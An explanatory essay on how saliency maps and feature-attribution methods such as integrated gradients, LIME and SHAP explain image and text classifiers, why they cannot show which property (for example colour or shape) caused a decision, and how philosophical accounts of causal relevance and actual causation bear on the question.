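# Explaining which property of an input caused an AI decision

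## What does a heatmap of an AI decision show?

Many AI systems take an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a job application, and sort it into one of several classes. Explaining such a decision means finding what about the input caused it. The most common tools highlight the part of the input that contributed most to the output, such as a region of an X-ray or certain words in a letter. But that part has many properties. A patch of skin, for example, has a colour, an outline, a texture and a size, and any of these could have made the difference. Finding out which one did is a problem for both computer science and the philosophy of causation.

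### Classifiers and attributions

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An image reaches it as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The model in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) passes this grid through eight layers of arithmetic and returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each kind of object on its list. Training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that govern the arithmetic, to bring its outputs closer to the labels on 1.3 million images, so nobody had to write a rule for recognising a dog. Anyone with access can inspect every weight and still not know why the model labelled a particular photograph "pomeranian".

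An attribution partly explains an AI decision by giving each part of one input (a pixel, a region or a word) a score for how much it contributed to one output. A heatmap, or saliency map, is an attribution drawn over an image as colour. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for these methods and their results.

### Five ways to compute the scores

The simplest method is to hide part of the image and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the model's probability for the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the model's top answer became "tennis ball". The method is slow because the model has to run again for every position. The results also depend on the size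 of the square. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* demonstrates this with a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs of cats all had a watermark in one corner. Covering that corner changed the answer from cat to dog. Hiding smaller boxes one at a time did not make the corner stand out, because the rest of the watermark remained visible.

Gradients take less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input number changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most. A colour pixel has three gradients, one for each colour channel. They kept only the largest, so the map has one value per pixel and doesn't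 show which channel it came from.

Gradients fail where a model's score has levelled off. Suppose a score climbs as a patch gets redder and then stays at its maximum. For a very red patch the gradient is zero, because slightly more or less red doesn't change the score, even though the redness is the whole reason the score is high. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user first picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, which for images is often plain black. The method changes the baseline into the real image in small steps, usually between 20 and 300, and computes the gradients at each step. A pixel's score is its average gradient across the steps multiplied by the difference between its values in the image and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference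 between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, apart from a small error because the number of steps is finite.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also hides parts of the input, but several at once. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight as its attribution. For text, it removes words instead of patches. The weighted sum only has to match the model on inputs close to this one, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity.

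SHAP divides credit among features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the average prediction, which is the prediction expected when none of the input's features are known. They then reveal the features one by one and credit each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. A feature's credit can depend on when it is revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. An image has far too many orders to try, so in practice the software approximates this average.

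These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically. Each method has its own way of treating a feature as absent and therefore compares the input with something different, so Sarpong and Commey don't take the disagreement as proof that one of the methods is broken. Researchers also disagree about what the maps are for, as Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*.

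### Places and properties

All five methods assign scores to locations in the input, such as pixels or words. A property is a characteristic of what is at that location, such as being red, square or polite. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that an explanation based on which patches are present or absent cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". This problem is easier to spot with sepia, which covers the whole picture, than when several properties share one small region.

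In the best-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the heatmaps marked a region, and viewers had to infer which property of it the model used. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's maps, which marked the background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that a heatmap can direct people's attention to the right place, but weaker evidence that the students learned which property the model was using there. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the cue as "snow (or light background at the bottom)", and testing the model on a husky on a pale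 carpet would separate the two.

One of Google PAIR's demonstration classifiers tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its heatmaps highlight the animal's face and body, so a viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned what cats look like.

Medical papers casually infer which property mattered from where a heatmap is bright. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* presents heatmaps of skin lesions from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on one of the network's late layers and gives a coarse map. From one benign and one malignant example, the paper concludes that its model mainly uses differences in the lesions' borders, as dermatologists do, and that this makes the model more reliable. But the map marks only the location of the border, while dermatologists check whether its outline is irregular. A model that responded to a sharp change of colour at the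 edge could highlight the same pixels. *TrustNet*, which concerns brain scans of stroke patients, treats heatmaps that fall on the damaged tissue as a sign that the lesion drives the decision. That may be true, but damaged tissue on such a scan is darker than its surroundings and also has a size, a shape and a position, and the maps don't show which of these the model needs.

### Faithful to the model or true of the world

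An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produces its output, and plausible if people find it believable. It can easily be one without the other. Molnar ran three methods on a photograph of a dog sitting by a book, which a model had classified as a greyhound. Two of them highlighted the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM's result looks absurd, but it is hard to tell whether the map is wrong or the model really did use the book, because there is no known correct explanation to compare the map with.

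Expert ratings of a heatmap measure how well it matches the experts' expectations, not how accurately it shows what the model used. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified chest X-rays. They judged that 95% corresponded at least partly with the region where they expected the abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. An inaccurate map could score well on these measures, and an accurate map of a model that relies on the wrong features should score poorly. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that clinics were already using saliency maps as a quality check on AI that helps to read X-rays, although the researchers it quoted found the maps too unreliable to validate individual decisions.

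*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes a further ambiguity in asking why a model made a decision. In a hypothetical example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. When Jack asks why, he could be asking what in his record led to the diagnosis or what is making him ill. A true answer to the first question can be a false answer to the second. Watson also discusses a real model that sorted pneumonia patients by risk. It gave those with a history of asthma a low probability of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending such patients quickly to intensive care, and the extra attention kept more of them alive. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" accurately describes that model, but a hospital that took it as a fact about asthma would put patients in danger.

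### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that any effect on the output comes through that variable. Watson gives the example of a drug that all the men in a study take and none of the women do. If the men do better, the reason could be the drug or their sex. Assigning the drug at random removes the link between sex and treatment. Intervening on a model is far easier than intervening on patients. If the model is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, an investigator can change any input and observe the result. If lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis, then the recorded heart rate was causally responsible for it.

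Watson regards all attempts to explain a model's outputs as attempts at causal explanation. Sarpong and Commey are stricter. They hold that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and count as causal only under assumptions that people seldom state. Part of this disagreement is over whether the question is about the model or about the world. Hiding a region and running the model again is a real intervention on the pixels, and the change in output is a real effect, even if it reveals nothing about hearts or lungs. But it is a poor way to find which property caused the decision, because it can remove several properties at once. For example, a grey box over a red square removes both the colour and the shape.

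### Four models and a red square

Take an image that holds one red square on a blank ground, and four models that answer "yes" or "no". The first responds to red, the second to square, the third only to red and square together, and the fourth to either. All of them answer "yes" to the red square. Their answers to other simple images set them apart:

| Image | Red | Square | Red and square | Red or square |
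|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Red circle | yes | no | no | yes |
| Blue square | no | yes | no | yes |
| Blue circle | no | no | no | no |
| Blank | no | no | no | no |

The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so the four models can produce the same heatmap. If the square is scarlet, it is also red, and anyone explaining the decision has to choose which of the two properties to name. Philosophers call red a determinable, meaning a general property, and scarlet one of its determinates, meaning a specific way of being red.

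For someone checking a medical model, each of the four columns corresponds to a different way the model can fail. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier flags a mole and the heatmap covers the mole. If the model responds to colour, a new camera or different lighting may change its answers. If it responds to outline, a blurred photograph may change them. A model that needs both signs can miss a cancer when either is faint, and a model that accepts either will flag harmless moles that have one of them.

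The same problem arises with text. A hiring program might rank an application highly and mark the phrase "captain of the women's chess team", which is evidence of leadership, an interest in chess and the applicant's sex. The program may be doing its job if it responds to leadership, but it is discriminating if it responds to sex. An auditor might delete the word "women's" and check whether the ranking changes. If either leadership or being a woman is enough for a high ranking, it won't change, because the applicant is still a captain. The auditor may then clear a program that favours women among applicants who show no leadership.

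## Can models that rely on different properties have the same heatmap?

They can, and the red square is the simplest case. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the output of all four models drops from 1 to 0 when the background colour fills the square. An attribution method that treats the square as a single region and scores it by this drop gives it a score of 1 for every model, so the four heatmaps are identical. SHAP gives the same result because a single region can be revealed in only one order.

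Changing one property at a time separates the models. The numbers below are drops in output:

| What the model responds to | Blank the region | Paint the square blue | Turn the square into a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red or square | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Heatmaps that score every pixel can differ even when region scores don't. A corner detector's heatmap may have its highest scores at a square's four corners, while the heatmap of a model that measures colour has even scores across the square. But models that rely on different properties can also have identical pixel scores. Suppose the background is black and the square has n pixels of pure red. One model measures redness by adding up the red values in the image and dividing by n. Another measures how much of the image is lit, in any colour, by adding up the highest of each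 pixel's three colour values and dividing by n. Both output 1 for the red square and 0 for a black image. With black as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every pixel in the square a score of 1/n for both models, all of it in the red channel, so even separate heatmaps for red, green and blue would be identical. If the square is painted blue, the redness model outputs 0 while the other still outputs 1.

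### What integrated gradients adds up

The formula for integrated gradients explains how this happens. For feature i of an input x, with baseline x′ and model F, the score is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). With only one feature, the result is F(x) − F(x′), the total change from the baseline to the input.

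Take two models with one input feature, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both rise from 0 to 1, so both give the feature a score of 1. At the input itself, however, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1:

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

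If x is the redness of a patch, making the patch slightly redder raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. Reading a positive score as "more red, higher output" is therefore wrong for g. A score of zero can also mislead. The model x − x² outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so it gets a score of 0, although its output falls as x increases past 1.

Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. A model that outputs the larger of x and 0.8 matches f everywhere above 0.8, but it already outputs 0.8 at the baseline, so its score is only 0.2. The difference comes entirely from how the models behave far from the input, near a baseline that the user chose.

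### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

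Sundararajan and colleagues presented completeness as a strength because the scores then account for the whole output. Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame it for the problem, because scores that must add up to a fixed total needn't track how the output responds when a feature changes.

They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the model responds to changes in one feature near its current value, and has two hypotheses, such as "increasing it raises the output" and "increasing it lowers the output". The user sees only the scores and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other is true. Both probabilities are for the worst case among the models that fit each hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting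 gives 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no way of reading complete and linear scores has a higher total:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. A black baseline normally satisfies this for a bright pixel. Second, for each hypothesis, the class of possible models must include models that behave as the hypothesis describes near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't meet it, and attribution methods generally describe them correctly.

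The proof works by changing a model far from the input, which can shift the score to any chosen value without changing the model's behaviour near the input. So for any score, there is a model with that score whose output rises with the feature near the input, and another whose output falls. A user who sees that score will reject "rises" with the same probability p for both models, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p.

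Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies to the objection that this is a worst case and that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. First, they prove that even for a very simple family of curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared attributions with how the outputs changed when one feature varied by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments are the stronger reply because they used networks trained in the usual way. In the image tests, though, each feature was a single pixel, and people seldom want to know the effect of one pixel.

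People draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. They correctly describe how the output responds to a small enough change, but "small enough" depends on the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) uses a different test. Given the model's answer for one input, an explanation is informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions that the model could be. A gradient fails this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because the model's slope could be completely different a tiny distance away. SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both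 become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple, with small slopes and curvature or shallow trees. Another remedy is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that, for ten pixels of a suspected watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a given level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if the limit on how fast the output can change is known. That is a lot of computation for ten pixels, but it answers the user's question about whether the model is sensitive to them.

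### From input features to properties

The theorem is about how a model responds to its input features, which are the numbers that go into it. In a loan application, a feature may already be a property people care about, such as income. In an image, the features are pixel values, and the colour of a square depends on many of them. Painting a red square blue changes the red and blue values of every pixel in it, while turning it into a circle changes only the pixels near its edge and corners. The theorem therefore doesn't directly prove that a pixel map cannot reveal reliance on colour.

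To apply the theorem to properties rather than features, someone has to specify which image goes with each combination of properties, for example by writing a program that draws a shape in a chosen colour. The drawing program and the classifier together form a model whose inputs are colour and shape, and an investigator can ask how its output responds to either. The theorem applies to complete and linear attributions over these inputs if colour and shape can vary by degrees and the combined models are rich enough. Interpreting pixel scores as scores for colour requires a further assumption about how pixels and colour are related.

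Even scores for the properties themselves can fail to show how a model uses them. Suppose the only inputs are "red" and "square", each either present or absent, and the baseline has neither. One model answers "yes" only when both are present, and the other answers "yes" when at least one is. When SHAP adds the properties one at a time, the property added second gets all the credit in the "both" model, and the property added first gets it all in the "at least one" model. Averaged over the two orders, red and square each get half the credit in both models. But changing only the colour of a red square changes the answer to "no" in the "both" model and has no effect in the other.

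When properties come in degrees, the choice of method also affects the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They considered a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

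### Maps of models trained with and without a clue

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps differ between models that learned to use different properties. They trained the same kind of image network on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark. In the third version, no photographs had it.

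The models learned to use the watermark differently. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the confounded models scored 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and animal as in their training images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced models scored 0.89 on both sets.

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with five methods. These included integrated gradients, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, for all three kinds of model. Whether the watermark was present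 explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2–3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, also highlighted the watermark.

In a well-known success for heatmaps, researchers in 2019 applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than the other. Clark and colleagues found that LRP also highlights watermarks for models that had no reason to learn them. The 2019 model may well have used the watermark, but the heatmap is weak evidence that it did.

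They also reversed the images' colour encoding, so that darker pixels had larger numbers. The pictures and the models' accuracy stayed essentially the same. Yet with integrated gradients, the SHAP variant and one of the LRP variants, adding the watermark now mostly lowered the importance assigned to its area. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why. With a baseline of zero, it multiplies the integral by the pixel's own value, so pixels with larger numbers tend to get larger scores whatever the model has learned.

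A second experiment comes closer to testing a property. Clark and colleagues stored pictures of animals and vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation, so lightness had its own input numbers. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Models trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where lightness was no longer a clue. But for four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was. The exception, an older method called deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered images only when the model had learned to use lightness as a clue.

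Some of the importance that the heatmaps assigned to the watermark may have been accurate. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half of the images had one, so the watermark did affect them. A model trained on balanced images might process the watermark to cancel it out. But the heatmaps barely distinguished using the watermark as a sign of a dog from being confused by it or cancelling it out. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with only the methods' default settings. They also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have helped to distinguish these cases.

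### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier, less demanding test. It compared a trained network's maps before and after its weights were replaced with random numbers. It also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights did. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, although the signs of the scores were scrambled.

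Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that these results partly reflect the choice of images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit, and the trained network's map could still be correct. They built tasks with two objects in each image, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. In their view, the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use it, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary test and reports that one of its own methods produced almost the same maps after the last three layers were randomized.

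Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient. A heatmap can change when training is undone and still be identical for two trained models, even if one uses redness and the other uses the amount of lit area.

### What people notice when they see a heatmap

People might fill some of these gaps by comparing many maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half also saw LRP heatmaps of those examples. Those with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the others. The improvement was small and only just statistically significant.

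The participants also listed features that they thought the network responded to. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general attributes such as colour, background, contrast and lighting. Highlightable features made up 83.9% of the features named by participants with heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by participants without them. For horses, participants without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often.

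This is good evidence that heatmaps change what people consider. It is less clear whether the change was for the better, because the study didn't establish which features the network used. The first group of features also included "outline" and "fur", so participants were sometimes naming a shape or a texture. But if a network relies on contrast or lighting, a heatmap could make users less likely to think of that property.

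### Maps of colours and shapes

A natural response is to add more information to the maps. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) adds information about colour. Its method, MC-RISE, paints random patches of an image red, green, blue, white or black, runs the model on thousands of these altered images, and makes one map per colour. A pixel's value in the red map is the model's average confidence when that pixel is painted red, minus its average confidence when the pixel is left unpainted.

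For a stop sign, the maps indicated that the red around the edge mattered. Painting a region different colours is an improvement over blanking it, because it would often distinguish a model that responds to red from one that responds to squares. However, a patch that covers only part of a square also adds new edges.

The method is less reliable for other properties. If painting a pixel lowers the model's confidence whichever of the five colours is used, Hatakeyama and colleagues conclude that texture matters there and colour does not. They used this rule to conclude that the shape of the white arrow on a blue road sign was what mattered. But if a model relies on yellow, which is not one of the five colours, all five would lower its confidence, and a viewer following this rule would wrongly rule out colour. A similar problem affects one of their own examples, in which a network mistook a priority-road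 sign for a different sign. Painting the centre red raised the network's confidence in the correct answer, so they suggested that it had made the error because red was missing. The centre of a German priority-road sign is yellow, so red may only have been the closest colour available.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) adds information about shape instead. It finds connected light and dark regions in an image and labels each with one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, such as circle, rectangle or elongated. It then estimates a Shapley value for each region by greying out different combinations of regions. The explanation can be written as a sentence, such as "A large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction."

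The labels play no part in the test, so a score for a "rectangle" doesn't explain the decision in terms of shape. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that a region's size and geometric label "only describe the player", meaning the region that receives the score. The method never changes a rectangle into a circle. On a mid-grey background, greying out the red square makes it disappear, so the "rectangle" gets a score of 1 for all four models, including the one that responds only to red. The result is more misleading on a black background, where greying out the red square leaves a grey square. The model that responds only to squares still outputs "yes", so the rectangle gets a score of 0. The model that responds only to red now outputs "no", and the explanation would be that a rectangle supports its prediction.

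In published tests, MorphoSHAP had the best results on four of five datasets when the researchers restored pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence recovered. In a study with 43 people, participants chose its explanations as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials. These tests measure whether the method found the right places and which explanations people prefer, but not whether a label such as "rectangle" names the property the model used. To find out whether being a rectangle mattered, an investigator would have to change the region's outline while keeping its position, area and colour the same, and then run the model again. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a model relies on fine textures. It also has no labels for colour.

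## What makes one property of a cause relevant and another idle?

Philosophers ask this question about causes of every kind. In their standard example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass because of the note's pitch and volume. The words she sings also have a meaning, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect", as Fred Dretske wrote in 1988 (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*).

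Dretske was interested in beliefs. If a belief moves a person's arm through brain chemistry, its content could be as idle as the soprano's words. Much of the work on causal relevance comes from this worry about the mind, but the distinction is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. Its shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour accounts for neither. So a property of a cause can be relevant to one property of the effect and idle for another. In a classifier, the redness of a patch could likewise determine the answer "yes", while its size determines whether the model's confidence is 0.8 or 0.9.

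### Events and their descriptions

Donald Davidson held that events cause other events however people describe them. He wrote in 1993 that calling the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" did not change its consequences. In *The Properties of Singular Causation*, Nanay (2009) tests this view on a singer, Ella, who sings "Shatter, shatter, shatter" at 80 decibels and breaks a glass. Her singing at 80 decibels and her singing those words are the same event. If only events matter, "her singing those words broke the glass" is as true as "her singing at 80 decibels broke the glass". Davidson therefore cannot say that the volume mattered and the words didn't.

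The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that critics may have misread Davidson. On its reading, "mental" and "physical" are two vocabularies for one world, so asking whether an event had its effect because it was mental makes as little sense as asking whether it had its effect because it was described in English or German. This defence works better for minds and brains than for Ella's singing, because her volume and her words are not two descriptions of one feature. She could have sung the same words quietly.

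Davidson's opponents can still accept that events are the causes. *On Causal Relevance* (Raymont, 2004) gives the example of a brick that breaks a window because of its mass, not its colour. The brick's striking the window is the only cause, and its properties explain why it had that effect. Raymont also cites Tim Crane's complaint that, without relevant properties, nothing in the world makes one explanation better than another.

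Like Davidson's view, attributions leave open which property of a cause was relevant. "This region caused the 'yes'" is true whether one calls the region the red patch or the square patch, because both names refer to the same pixels.

### Property instances

Some philosophers fill the gap with tropes, which are single instances of properties. Two black cars may match exactly in colour, but each has its own blackness. Douglas Ehring holds that tropes are causes. Other trope theorists hold that events are the causes, and that an event has its effects in virtue of its tropes. On either view, a red square has its own redness and its own squareness in the same pixels, and it may be that only one of them produced the "yes".

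Trope theorists also use the idea to connect mental and physical properties. Pain in general is not one type of brain state, because animals with different brains can all feel pain. But one person's pain on one occasion could be the same trope as a state of that person's brain, so there would be no need to choose between them as the cause.

Paul Noordhof and Sophie Gibb object that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose that the redness of a scarlet square is exactly like the redness of a crimson one. If each redness is the same trope as the square's particular shade, then scarlet is exactly like crimson, which is false. Nanay agrees that this defeats the usual version of the theory. He proposes instead that tropes are like points in a space, with similar ones close together, and that general properties are groups of tropes that people make to suit their interests. "Red" and "scarlet" are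 then a wider and a narrower group that contain the same trope.

This may be a good account of what relevance is, but it doesn't provide a test for it. The redness of one square exists only in that image. To find out whether that redness mattered, an investigator has to run the model on other images and decide which of their colours count as similar, and that requires general properties again.

### Counterfactuals and laws

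Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed a test in 1987. As the Encyclopedia presents it, a property of one event brings about a property of another on four conditions:

1. The first event caused the second.
2. Each event had the property in question.
3. The effect would have lacked its property if the cause had lacked its own.
4. The link between the two properties is not a matter of logic or metaphysics, as it would be if one were part of the definition of the other.

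Ella's words don't meet the third condition, because the glass would have shattered whatever she had sung at that volume. Auditors apply the same condition when they change one property of an input and run the model again.

The condition does not specify what would replace the missing property. Braun (1995), in *Causally relevant properties*, pointed out that if a note that broke a glass had not had its exact volume, it might well have had a slightly different one and still broken the glass. The volume would then seem irrelevant. Šuster (2001), in *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism*, replies that the test should remove a property along with its near neighbours, which means considering what a considerably different volume would have done. How different it has to be depends on the case. A push of almost any force opens an ordinary door, while the secret mechanism of a tomb in an Indiana Jones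 film may need an exact force and angle. To test whether the red in an image was relevant, someone has to choose which colour replaces it, and the choice can affect the result.

The test can also count irrelevant properties as relevant. Suppose God had decided to let the glass shatter only if the note meant "shatter". The meaning would then pass all four conditions, but the Encyclopedia holds that it would still be irrelevant to the breaking. Such irrelevance is less obvious in software. Suppose a filter changes every "yes" to "no" unless the file's name contains a certain word. The classifier never uses the word, but the whole system's output depends on it, and an auditor would want to know about that dependence.

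Jerry Fodor wanted a stronger connection than this. He held that a property makes a difference if a law of nature makes it sufficient for the effect, at least when other things are equal. A law connects loud notes of the right pitch with broken glass, but no law connects the word "shatter" with broken glass. For a classifier, the counterpart of a law is a general truth about its answers, such as "every red image gets a 'yes'".

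The counterfactual test and Fodor's law-based test give the same result for Ella but different results for the "either" model, which outputs "yes" for anything red or square. Changing only the colour or only the shape of a red square makes no difference, because a blue square and a red circle also get a "yes". Neither colour nor shape is relevant by the counterfactual test, but at least one of them must have mattered, because a blue circle gets a "no". Both are relevant by Fodor's test, because every red image and every square gets a "yes".

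The results are reversed for the "both" model, which answers "yes" only to red squares. Colour and shape each pass the counterfactual test, but neither is sufficient unless "other things being equal" includes the presence of the other property.

A stricter test has the same problem. In Ernest Sosa's example, a loud gunshot kills someone, but its loudness is irrelevant because a silenced shot would have been just as deadly. LePore and Loewer took the principle to be that a property is irrelevant if some other property would have produced the effect without it. They rejected it because it would make brain states irrelevant too. If a desire to drink had involved slightly different neurons, the person would still have reached for the glass. Šuster thinks they misapplied the test by replacing a property with a very similar one, and offers an amended version in which the other property must be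 one that the cause actually has. But even this version counts both properties as irrelevant in the "either" model, because the square's shape and colour would each have been enough without the other.

### Actual causation

When two things happen and each would have been enough for the effect, philosophers call the effect overdetermined. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that covers such cases, and Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a later version of it to image models. The definition represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how they affect each other. A set of variables, with the values they actually had, is an actual cause of an outcome if:

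- the variables had those values and the outcome occurred;
- changing them would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The set can contain more than one variable, which solves the problem with the "either" model. If the variables are colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), and the input is a red square, changing only one variable leaves the answer at "yes". Changing both produces a blue circle and the answer "no", so the actual cause is the colour and the shape together. In the "both" model, changing either variable is enough to get a "no", so colour and shape are two separate actual causes.

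This could easily mislead someone into thinking that the "either" model needed both properties. Chockler and Halpern instead require an explanation to guarantee the outcome in all the situations under consideration and to contain nothing unnecessary. At least one part of it must also belong to an actual cause whenever the explanation and the outcome are both present. In their example, three people can vote for a candidate, and one vote is enough to win. If two of them do, the actual cause of the victory is the two votes together, but each vote is an explanation by itself. The red square in the "either" model is similar because it has two properties and either one is enough.

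Applied to the red square, the two definitions separate all four models:

| What the model responds to | Actual cause of the "yes" | Explanation of the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Red |
| Square | Square | Square |
| Red and square | Red; also square, separately | Red and square together |
| Red or square | Red and square together | Red; also square, separately |

What counts as an explanation depends on the details of the definition. Halpern published it in 2016, and in 2021 Mothilal and colleagues used a modified version that requires some part of the explanation to be an actual cause on its own. Under the modified version, only all three votes together count as an explanation in the election, which Chockler and Halpern consider unreasonable. It would also give the "both" and "either" models the same explanation for the red square, "red and square together".

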